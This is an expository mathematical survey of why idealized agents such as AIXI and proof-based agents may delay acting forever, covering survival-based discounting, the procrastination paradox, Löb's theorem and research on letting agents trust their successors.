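A discount factor could simply describe the agent's chances of survival, in which case nobody would have to choose it. Suppose that an undiscounted agent in wait-or-take dies before the next cycle with probability h, and that death ends all reward. Taking in cycle k is worth (k−1)/k. Waiting one cycle and then taking is worth k/(k+1), multiplied by the chance of living that long. Waiting therefore pays exactly when

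$$(1-h)\,\frac{k}{k+1}>\frac{k-1}{k}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-h>\frac{k^2-1}{k^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h<\frac{1}{k^2}$$

A constant risk acts like geometric discounting, but if the risk declines as the agent gets older, everything depends on how fast:

| Risk of dying after cycle k | Chance of living forever, from cycle 2 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | takes in cycle 10 or 11 (tie) |
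| 1/(10k) | 0 | takes in cycle 10 or 11 (tie) |
| 1/k² | 0.5 | ties in every cycle |
| 1/k³ | 0.81 | waits forever |

In the last row, the agent has a 19% chance of dying at some point, yet it never has a reason to take the reward. Over the long run, its choice depends on the total risk still ahead. If the chance of ever dying from cycle k onward is below 1/k in every cycle, waiting long enough always beats taking the reward now. If that chance rises above 1/k in some cycle, there is a best time to take the reward, and the agent takes it then.

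An agent that knows its risk of death can make this comparison directly. AIXI has to estimate the risk, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied that estimate in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, and no procedure can find and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities the mixture gives the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent maximizing reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

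They also prove that in any computable environment the estimate tends to zero along AIXI's own history, even if the true risk stays high, because the agent learns only from cycles it survives. If one environment kills the agent with probability 1% per cycle and another is safe but otherwise identical, each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.99. After 100 cycles the odds have fallen to 37% of their starting value, and after 1,000 cycles to 0.004%.

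Suppose an agent in wait-or-take starts with equal belief in these two environments and no others. If the opportunities begin at its birth, it takes in cycle 15 and earns 0.933. If they begin after it has survived 1,000 cycles, it never takes, because its total estimated risk is already too small. If the true risk is 1% per cycle, this agent is certain to die waiting.

Whether AIXI would do the same depends on how quickly its estimate falls. If the estimate falls more slowly than 1/k², AIXI eventually takes the reward; if it falls faster, AIXI may not. The proof by Martin and colleagues bounds the sum of squared prediction errors over the agent's life. That sum is finite whether the estimate falls like 1/k, 1/k² or 1/k³, so the proof doesn't give a rate for individual cycles.

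A lower bound does follow from Hutter's weights, by a short argument that is not in their paper. For every n, the mixture contains a program that runs wait-or-take for n cycles and then stops. To specify it, one needs a description of wait-or-take and of the number n, and the second takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. The program's weight is therefore at least c/(n (log₂ n)²) for some positive constant c. An agent that has waited until cycle k has seen no evidence against the program that stops right then, so its estimated risk is at least about

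$$\frac{c}{k\,(\log_2 k)^2}$$

This falls more slowly than 1/k². An agent that knew the rules of wait-or-take and used these weights for its date of death would eventually take the reward, but the constant could be so small that the agent waits an extremely long time first.

AIXI is uncertain about much more than its date of death, so the argument doesn't settle what AIXI would do. Its mixture also contains equally simple programs in which waiting until cycle n brings a large reward, and these give AIXI a reason to wait.

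Another reason to doubt that the risk of death would make AIXI act is that its estimate of that risk falls to zero only for the actions it performs. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never learns whether jumping is fatal. Similarly, an agent that keeps waiting in wait-or-take learns that waiting is safe, but not whether taking is.

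A fading risk of death also could not replace discounting in general. An agent that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle has a finite expected total only if its expected lifespan is finite. A risk of 2/k in cycle k is enough to make the lifespan finite in expectation, but a risk of 1/k² leaves a 50% chance of living forever. AIXI always gives some weight to environments that never end, so its expected total remains infinite.

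The substitution also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Death counts as a reward of 0, so it is the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues show that if all rewards are negative, AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can. A risk of death would then make waiting more attractive. Shifting the scale has no such effect when the agent's probabilities add up to 1.

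### Rewards earned before the end

The calculations above count every reward that the agent lives to receive. The older definition of value for an infinite-horizon AIXI, which *On the Computability of AIXI* calls the iterative value, leaves some of them out. It adds up the rewards in each history that reaches cycle m, weights the total by the probability of that history, and lets m grow. A history that ends drops out of the calculation, along with every reward the agent received in it, so the agent plans as if only endless histories mattered.

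Leike and Hutter show the consequence with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent maximizing the iterative value chooses the second action.

The recursive value instead weights each reward by the probability that the agent survives to receive it, so the agent chooses 1. The two definitions agree for AIμ in an environment that never ends, but they differ for AIXI because its mixture includes programs that stop.

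If the risk of death in wait-or-take is the same whatever the agent does, it acts as a discount only under the recursive value, where it gives the agent a reason to hurry. The iterative value multiplies the payoff of every plan by the same chance of living forever. If that chance is 1/2, taking in cycle k is worth (k−1)/(2k), so waiting another cycle is always better. If the chance is 0, every policy scores 0, including never taking.

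### How closely a program can approach AIXI

Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive value for a different reason, which was that it is easier to compute. No program can compute AIXI exactly. If one could, an environment could run that program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions matched the program's output, and give a reward of 1 forever once they didn't. AIXI would never deviate from the program's output, and would learn to expect almost no reward from following it. But this environment would keep a positive weight in the mixture, so deviating would always have an expected value of at least that weight. AIXI would eventually have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes it.

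The next best thing is a limit-computable agent. A program for such an agent gives a provisional answer at any time and keeps revising it. The answers settle on the right one, although the program can't tell when they have. Harder problems need limits inside limits, where each provisional answer is itself the result of an endless computation. Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for discounted agents with an endless life amount to the following numbers of nested limits:

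| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a computable environment that never ends | 1 | 0 (computable) |
| AIXI with the recursive value | 2 | 1 (limit computable) |
| AIXI with the iterative value | 3 | 2 |

The first row also assumes a computable discount. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least some choices of programming language, one limit is not enough to compute even an ε-optimal policy for the iterative AIXI.

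Exact optimality requires an extra limit because two actions can tie. A program can eventually establish that one action is worth more than another, but it can't confirm that two are worth exactly the same just by approximating their values more closely. An ε-optimal agent doesn't need to determine whether they tie. The iterative value requires another limit because extending the calculation by one cycle can add rewards or, when some histories end, remove them. With the recursive value and non-negative rewards, extending the calculation can only add rewards, so a program can approach the total from below.

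By the continuity bound, AIμ with γ = 0.99 needs to plan only 459 cycles ahead to come within 0.02 of the optimal value, because everything after that carries less than 1% of the weight. Without discounting, no cutoff has this property, and in wait-or-take, rewards worth almost 1 remain beyond any date.

### What the AIXIjs simulations tested

Lamont and colleagues used AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator for universal agents, to simulate the choice between rewards of 4 and a repeatable six-step path to 1,000. The agent planned by sampling possible futures. In most runs, it looked ten steps ahead and used 10,000 samples.

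Besides geometric discounting, Lamont and colleagues tried hyperbolic weights, 1/(1+κd) for a reward d cycles away, which are not time-consistent. They varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent, which they describe as "eternally procrastinating", planned in every cycle to take one more small reward and then set out on the path. It never set out, and earned 792 instead of 33,000.

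They also tested power weights proportional to 1/t^1.01, where t is the agent's age. This agent took only small rewards for about 100 cycles, then sometimes took them and sometimes followed the path, and finally followed the path every time. It earned 15,412. Its behaviour fits the prediction that an agent with power weights becomes more patient with age.

But the published formulas don't fully explain these results. At κ = 1.8, setting out at once has a discounted value of about 100, while taking one small reward first is worth about 89, so an exact planner wouldn't delay. With power weights, the path is already worth about 164 in cycle 1, while seven cycles of small rewards are worth only about 10. The paper also reports that agents with a smaller κ were short-sighted, but in the formula a smaller κ makes an agent more patient. The approximate search, or some detail of the program, probably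 influenced when the agents switched. The simulations illustrate how an inconsistent agent can postpone a plan indefinitely, but they are weak evidence about which discounts cause this.

These experiments don't cover the undiscounted case. The tested values of γ went up to 1.0, but even at 1.0 the agent gives full weight to the next ten cycles and none to later ones, so it has a moving horizon. The task also has no reward that grows with waiting, since following the path at once earns about 167 per cycle on average and starting later earns no more. In a wait-or-take task run in the same simulator with γ = 1.0, the agent would presumably keep waiting, but this would be due to its ten-step horizon.

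### Goals other than a sum of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter study when an optimal policy exists for a much wider class of goals. In their version of AIXI, a utility function assigns a number to the whole history of actions and percepts, and the environment needn't supply rewards. This covers, for example, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising observations. An optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. The proof uses the same argument as for discounted rewards.

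Some continuous goals involve no discounting in the usual sense. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent finishes a job by cycle 1,000 and 0 otherwise is continuous, even though it gives the agent no reason to prefer finishing early to finishing just in time. If the function is instead 1 for finishing at any time, it is not continuous, because even after a billion cycles with the job unfinished, the final utility could still be 0 or 1.

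Continuity also brings back the time scale that Hutter objected to. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function on infinite histories is bounded, and for every ε > 0 there is a date, the same for all histories, after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. A designer who replaces rewards with a general utility function therefore still has to decide, at least implicitly, how soon the future stops mattering.

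With a general utility function, the designer also has to decide what the missing probability in AIXI's mixture means. If it means death, the utility function must assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next, so that the agent assumes the worst continuation the missing probability allows. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the result is again the recursive value. Wait-or-take meets these conditions, so a risk of death has the same effect there under either interpretation.

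The two interpretations can lead to different choices even when every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and a perilous one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the safe action has value 1 and always choosing the perilous one has value 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, so always choosing the perilous action has value 4/3 and is better than always choosing the safe one.

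## The procrastination paradox, 2013

In wait-or-take, each delay brings a larger reward and no policy is best. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a problem in which delay gains nothing and acting at once is optimal. Agents that rely on formal proofs can still postpone the action forever, because each of them proves that a later one will do it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists his note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, among the results of a workshop held that December.

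Much of the workshop's research concerned how an agent can trust its successor, the agent that acts next. The successor may be a later self, a rewritten version or a newly built agent. If it reasons better than the first agent, the first agent can't predict exactly what it will do. The first agent then needs a general argument for trusting it, such as that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true.

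### One button, infinitely many agents

Each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on without end has one agent, which can press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Pressing carries no utility penalty.

Each agent waits if it can prove that some later agent will press, and presses otherwise. This rule is idealized, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists, but it looks sensible. An agent that is sure of a later press gains nothing by pressing, and any other agent secures its utility of 1 by pressing now.

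Agent 0 can reason as follows:

1. Agent 1 follows the rule, so it either presses or has a proof that a later agent will press.
2. If agent 1 presses, someone presses after step 0.
3. If agent 1 has a proof, and what it proves is true, someone presses after step 0 in this case too.
4. Someone therefore presses after step 0 whatever agent 1 does.

This is a proof that a later agent will press the button, so agent 0 waits. Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on. No agent ever presses the button, so they all get 0, although any of them could have had 1.

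The argument is like a mathematical induction without a base case. Agent 0 relies on agent 1, which relies on agent 2, and so on, but no agent's confidence comes from an actual press. The reasoning would be correct if there were a last agent. That agent would have no successors, so it couldn't prove that one of them would press (unless its proof system were inconsistent). It would therefore press, and all the earlier agents would have been right to wait.

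### Löb's theorem

Step 3 is the one that needs trust. To see what it demands, suppose that the agents reason in a formal system S that contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so "S proves A" becomes a statement about numbers, written □A. An agent that trusted its own system would accept □A → A for every statement A. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible for a consistent system:

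$$\text{If } S \text{ proves } \Box A\to A,\ \text{then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → A, or "if S proves L, then A". If S proved L, it would also prove □L → A. It would prove □L too, and so it would prove A. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves □L → □A. Now suppose that S also proves □A → A. Then S proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L, so S proves L. S therefore also proves □L, and from that it proves A.

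If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A means that S is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. More generally, S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it already proves, and for those the implication is no help.

An agent therefore can't use the general argument to approve a successor that reasons in the same system. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on self-modifying agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45. All of them become inconsistent once the language allows self-referential sentences. In the formal model of *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein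 and Soares, 2014), naive approaches run into either the Löbian obstacle or the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever.

In the button problem, lack of trust does no harm. Suppose every agent uses PA. A later agent presses only if PA fails to prove some statement, which would imply that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A proof in PA that a later agent presses would therefore give a proof in PA of PA's consistency. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, so every agent presses, starting with agent 0. But these agents could never leave a job to an equally capable successor, even when that would be better.

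### Yudkowsky's theorem

One apparent way around Löb's theorem is to give each agent its own theory. Agent n uses theory T_n, which proves that whatever T_{n+1} proves is true, but doesn't prove this about itself. Yudkowsky's theorem is that in any infinite sequence of such theories, every theory is unsound, meaning that it proves something false about the natural numbers.

The theorem assumes that every theory contains PA and that a program can list the sequence, so that each theory can refer to the next. The proof is the button problem written in arithmetic. Let P(n) mean that agent n presses, let L(n) mean that some agent after n presses, and let □_n stand for provability in T_n. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences provides a formula with

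$$P(n)\leftrightarrow\neg\,\Box_n L(n),\qquad L(n)\leftrightarrow\exists m>n\;P(m)$$

For any n, the theory T_n then proves each of the following:

- P(n+1) or □_{n+1}L(n+1), by the definition of P.
- If □_{n+1}L(n+1), then L(n+1), because T_n affirms T_{n+1}.
- L(n) in either case, because agent n+1 and all the agents after it come later than agent n.

So T_n proves L(n), and by definition agent n doesn't press. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses, and every theory T_n has proved a false statement, L(n).

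The agents and the button are only a way to describe the formulas. The conclusion holds for any such sequence of theories, regardless of the goals or actions of the agents that use them. A different decision rule could therefore get the button pressed, but the theories would still be unsound.

Logicians already knew that an endless sequence can reproduce the effects of self-reference. In Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite list says that all the later ones are untrue. None refers to itself, but there is no consistent way to assign them truth values. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) makes similar constructions in arithmetic. It unrolls "I am provable" into an endless sequence and shows that the resulting sentence is provable by Löb's theorem, just as the original is.

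### A press at no ordinary time step

A theory can prove false statements without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each affirms the next.

The simplest attempt fails. Let each T_n consist of PA and the principle that whatever T_{n+1} proves is true. The theories then differ only in their numbering. Raising every index by one turns a contradiction in T_0 into a contradiction in T_1, and T_0 can prove this. T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, since it holds that whatever T_1 proves is true. T_0 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

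Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the renumbering by having T_n affirm T_{n+1} only if n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof, and even PA can verify this for any particular n, so each theory does affirm the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, as the renumbering argument requires, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

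T_0 then proves that some agent presses. For each n, it also proves that agent n does not press, because it can check T_n's proof of L(n). This makes T_0 ω-inconsistent, but it contains no outright contradiction, because a proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many agents.

Since T_0 is consistent, all its axioms hold in some mathematical structure. That structure contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "nonstandard" elements larger than all of them. The press occurs at one of these nonstandard steps, which no agent ever reaches.

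In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories, whenever the check succeeds at step m, T_m affirms its successor and proves L(m), so agent m waits. PA proves this for all m at once. An agent can therefore press only at a step whose number codes a contradiction in ZFC. T_0 proves that some agent presses, so it also proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

An agent that reasons in T_0 has a false belief from the start, even if it never builds a successor. The problem therefore doesn't depend on an agent having infinitely many successors, which perhaps no real agent will. For example, if a computer searches for a contradiction in ZFC and will print a result when it finds one, the agent is certain that the search will succeed and might wait forever for the printout. Designers who know in advance how many successors there will be don't need an endless sequence.

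### Finite and endless chains of theories

Safe theories exist for a limited number of successors. Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ add the principle that everything PA₀ proves is true, let PA₂ add the same principle about PA₁, and so on. Every theory in this sequence is sound, and each proves this principle only for the theories before it.

Suppose that in the button problem, agents 0, 1 and 2 use PA₃, PA₂ and PA₁, and agent 3 and all later agents use plain PA. Agent 3 can't prove that anyone will press after it, so it presses. Agents 2, 1 and 0 each prove that a later agent will press, so they wait. This time they are right, because agent 3 does press.

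But the ladder has a lowest rung, so an agent that starts with PA₃ can hand over only three times. After that, the agent in charge can no longer affirm its successor. Starting higher only delays this. The combined theory PA_ω contains and affirms every PA_k, so it allows chains of any finite length, but the first successor must use some particular PA_k. If k is 1,000, then 1,000 handovers remain. One can build theories above PA_ω and number them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of successors down this ladder still ends.

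Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove. Goodstein sequences, most of which grow to enormous numbers before falling to zero, are a well-known example. PA can prove for each particular starting number that the sequence reaches zero, but it can't prove that this holds for all starting numbers. PA₁ can, because it assumes that whatever PA proves is true. A successor with the next weaker theory may therefore be unable to solve problems that its maker could.

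Whether an endless chain can exist without false theorems depends on how much each theory proves about the next one's correctness. The statement "some agent presses" means that there is a step m such that no number codes a proof of L(m) in T_m. Logicians call a statement Σ₂ if it has this form, "for some x, for all y", followed by a condition a program can check. Yudkowsky's proof only needs each theory to prove that the next has no false Σ₂ theorems. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states that if a program can list an infinite sequence of theories, and each proves this about the next, then at least one of them has a false Σ₂ theorem. For the simpler Σ₁ statements, such as "this program eventually stops", the same paper reports that an infinite computable sequence of this kind can exist without false Σ₁ theorems.

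| What each theory affirms about the next | Example of a statement this covers | Can an endless chain be free of errors about such statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | This program never stops | Yes |
| Σ₁ statements | This program eventually stops | Yes |
| Σ₂ statements | Some agent presses the button | Not if a program can list the theories |
| Π¹₁ statements | Claims about all sets of numbers | No |

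In the last row, it doesn't matter whether a program can list the theories. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) proves that no such infinite sequence of theories exists, provided they contain a certain basic theory of numbers and sets of numbers. One can then give each theory an ordinal rank that falls with every step, as on the ladder. For most theories, this rank equals the ordinal that proof theorists already used to measure the theory's strength.

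*On the hierarchy of natural theories* left open whether a list that is only limit computable could succeed for Σ₂ statements. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) studies sequences whose defining formulas may be too complex for a program to follow. The paper requires each theory to refer to the next through the defining formula and to prove that something satisfies this formula. The computable case matters most for agents because a real agent has to construct its successor.

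The consistency row comes from another report of the December workshop, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013), which keeps the check on ZFC but draws a weaker conclusion from it. The theory T_n is PA with one extra axiom: if n doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC, then T_{n+1} is consistent. Each T_n can again perform the check for its own n, so it proves that T_{n+1} is consistent.

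The proof that these theories are themselves consistent is short. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of T_n then has no effect, so T_n is just PA. T_{n−1} is PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on up to T_0, which is reached in finitely many steps. ZFC can prove that every theory built this way is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent. Now suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. ZFC could verify this, and would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is too. The later theories are also consistent, because a contradiction in T_{n+1} would produce one in T_n. The extra axioms are therefore true, and all the theories are sound.

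In the button problem, agents with these theories do better than agents with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories. Agent 0 waits only if it has proved that a later agent presses the button, and because its theory is sound, a later agent does press it. This holds for any sequence of sound theories.

However, each agent can accept only some of its successor's conclusions. An agent that knows T_{n+1} is consistent can accept T_{n+1}'s proofs that something never happens, because any counterexample could be checked, and T_{n+1} would then prove it and contradict itself. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", if a bounded computation can tell whether the world still exists at a given time. Consistency alone gives the agent no reason to accept a proof that someone will press a button.

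These theories get weaker along the sequence, because each proves the consistency of the next, which the next can't prove itself. But Fallenstein shows that the usual ordinal measure of strength must eventually stop falling, since ordinals can't decrease forever. From then on, each agent can hand over to a successor of the same strength by that measure, and this can continue indefinitely.

### Weaver on machines that can't accept each other's proofs

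The mathematician Nik Weaver took part in the workshop and finished *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a paper on the Löbian obstacle, on December 20. Weaver imagines a machine that reasons in a system S and may perform a certain action only after verifying a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S and reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable in S, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general conclude that A is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.

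The machine can have the same trouble with its own proofs. There may be a short proof that S proves A even when the shortest proof of A itself is astronomically long. Weaver notes that letting the machine also act on a proof that A is provable would solve both problems.

This rule is still too narrow. The machine may prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Any system like S can also prove the general statement that, for every number n, it can prove n isn't the code of a contradiction in S. But it can't prove that no number is the code of a contradiction, because that would establish its own consistency. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a related example. A theorem prover displays a statement once it has found a proof of it, or a proof that there is a proof, or a proof of that, and so on. An AI that reasons in just the same way can use the result if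 the prover also displays the number of layers, but not otherwise.

The machine also cannot ignore the word "provable" everywhere it occurs. PA proves that if PA is consistent, then it is not provable that PA is consistent. Without "provable", this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is not consistent", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. One may infer that A is assertible from A, but one may not infer A from the claim that A is assertible. The law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true, doesn't apply to claims about assertibility. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the system can't infer that it is consistent from the claim that its consistency is assertible.

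A machine that treats assertibility as permission to act can handle all of these cases except the theorem prover with an unknown number of layers. If the assistant has proved A, then A is assertible. If A is true or provable, then A is assertible. If every instance of a general statement is provable, the general statement is assertible. Weaver also proves that if S is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic. Nor does it prove that a false statement is assertible, that its assertibility is assertible, and so on to any depth. This guarantee has to come from outside the system, since a system that could prove it would prove its own consistency.

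The guarantee prevents endless waiting in the button problem. Suppose each agent waits if it can prove that a later press is assertible. If agent 0 waits, a later press must happen, because the system doesn't prove false statements of arithmetic to be assertible. The old argument for waiting fails because each agent adds a layer of assertibility. If agent 1 has proved that a later press is assertible, agent 0 can conclude only that it is assertible that a later press is assertible. Agent 0's rule requires a proof that the press itself is assertible, so this conclusion doesn't allow it to wait.

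### How the button differs from wait-or-take

| | Wait-or-take | Button problem |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more delay | Raises the reward from (k−1)/k to k/(k+1) | None, provided someone presses later |
| Best policy | None | Press now |
| Why the agent waits | Later opportunities are worth more | It has proved that someone will press later |
| Is that reason correct? | Yes | No |
| Result of waiting forever | 0 | 0 |

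The button problem is closest to the version of wait-or-take in which the reward is exactly 1 no matter when the agent takes it. In both, acting now is optimal and one more delay is harmless. But the wait-or-take agent relies only on what its later selves could still achieve, whereas an agent in the button problem relies on a prediction of what its successors will do, and with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories that prediction is false.

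Accurate predictions therefore help in the button problem but not in the original wait-or-take problem. A pattern of choices is stable, in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, if no single self would want to depart from it. Wait-or-take has no stable pattern, while the button problem has many. Any pattern in which agents press infinitely often is stable, because every agent gets 1. A pattern in which nobody presses after step 50 is unstable, because agent 51 would get 0 and would do better to press. Agents with sound theories always end up in a stable pattern, since an agent waits only if a later one will press.

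In both problems, the agent's reason to wait at each step is a value at the next step, which depends on the step after that, much as in the inflated solutions of the Bellman equation. But a sound proof system wouldn't help the agent in wait-or-take, because that agent has made no false prediction. In the button problem, a rule to press whenever pressing is at least as good as waiting would make the agent press at step 0, but T_0 would still prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

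## Attempts to let agents trust successors without endless deferral, 2014 to 2026

Agents that trust their successors too readily can leave the button unpressed forever, but an agent that can't trust them at all has to do everything itself. From 2014 onwards, researchers looked for a way to ensure that some agent presses the button while still letting agents rely on much of what their successors prove.

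### Reasoning about a smarter successor

In January 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares published a paper on reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, which they called Vingean reflection after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that such reasoning has to be abstract because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it was trying to win.

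AIXI doesn't have the problem of trusting its successors, because its formula computes what its later selves will do after every possible history. An agent that will improve can't compute this.

In their 2014 model, Fallenstein and Soares gave the agent a safe fallback action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and performs the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't.

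In the button problem, an agent presses the button by default and considers a proposal to wait and leave an identical agent in charge. If all the agents reason in ZFC, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving that waiting is just as good, so it presses, as agents that use PA do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, although it also stops the agent from approving a harmless rewrite of its own code.

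The same difficulty affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than carrying on. The machine can't prove that its proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if the machine's system were inconsistent, carrying on might by luck lead it to approve the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

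### Discounting and trust in proofs

Fallenstein and Soares also showed that discounting lets agents trust more of what their successors prove. They started from Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories, in which each agent can accept its successor's proofs that something never happens. "Action a is at least as good as the fallback" doesn't look like a claim of this kind, because it compares two infinite sums. But if the rewards and weights are computable and the weights have a finite, computable sum, it is equivalent to the following:

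$$\text{for all } T, T':\quad \sum_{t\le T}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t>T}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t\le T'}\gamma_t\,u_t(\text{fallback})$$

Here u_t is the expected reward at step t, between 0 and 1. On the left side, action a gets the highest possible reward at every step after T. If the claim is false, a computer can find a T and a T′ that refute it, so the claim means that no such pair will ever be found.

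Suppose the agents receive a reward of 1 at every step from the press onwards, with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Pressing now is worth 10, and waiting is worth at most 9. After 22 steps, the weighted rewards from pressing already total more than 9, which refutes the claim that waiting is as good. A sound theory can't prove that claim, so the agent presses at once. It can still approve any number of rewrites, because it can accept its successors' comparisons of discounted totals.

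### Repairs based on proofs

Another repair, model polymorphism, lets an agent keep the same proof system. Roughly, the agent proves that its plan is safe at every level of an infinite hierarchy, and moves down one level each time it relies on a successor's proof. It can move down only finitely many times from any level, so the reasoning has a base case. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

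In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the technique in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They first built a version of "if A is provable, then A" that works once. It assumes a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory can't prove it exists. The successor can't use the same assumption, so repeated self-replacement requires an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals.

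| Proof system | Does anyone press? | What an agent can accept from its successor |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC for every agent | Yes, agent 0 | Nothing merely because the successor has proved it |
| ZFC with seven stronger theories above it | Yes, agent 7 at the latest | Everything, for seven handovers |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain | No | Everything, but the theories are unsound |
| Fallenstein's endless chain | Yes | Proofs that something never happens |
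| The same chain with discounted rewards | Yes, agent 0 | The same, including comparisons of discounted totals |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | That its future decisions will be safe |

An agent that uses model polymorphism trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the one it faces now. If it saw a copy solve the same hard problem, it couldn't save time by imitating the copy. Agents that use an endless chain of theories can trust a slightly modified successor but not an unmodified one, so they have to rewrite themselves repeatedly.

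All of these agents look only for an action that is good enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that results on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited decision procedures of this kind. In the button problem, these agents can accept waiting because it only has to be as good as pressing. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's more general aim of an agent that approves the construction of highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

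Agents that share one proof system can sometimes use Löb's theorem to trust each other. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, agent n can quit for 0, explode for −10, or continue, which earns 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent obtains. Continuing forever is worth 2 to agent 0. Each agent goes through a list of claims, such as "continuing is worth at least 1", and acts on the first one it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA). If every agent starts with a suitable claim about continuing, they can all prove it using Löb's theorem, and they all continue. But if the next agent first tests whether exploding is worth more than −10, the current agent can't prove in PA that this test will fail, because PA can't prove its own consistency. The current agent then quits. This kind of trust is fragile because it depends on the order of the claims.

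### Reflective oracles

An agent that replaces proofs with probabilities might avoid Löb's theorem. Paul Christiano and others tried this with a probabilistic logic, but Fallenstein found that it allows the same endless procrastination. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a simpler construction that grew out of that logic. It defines an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device.

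A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle O must answer as follows:

$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. The conditions apply only to programs that halt with probability 1.

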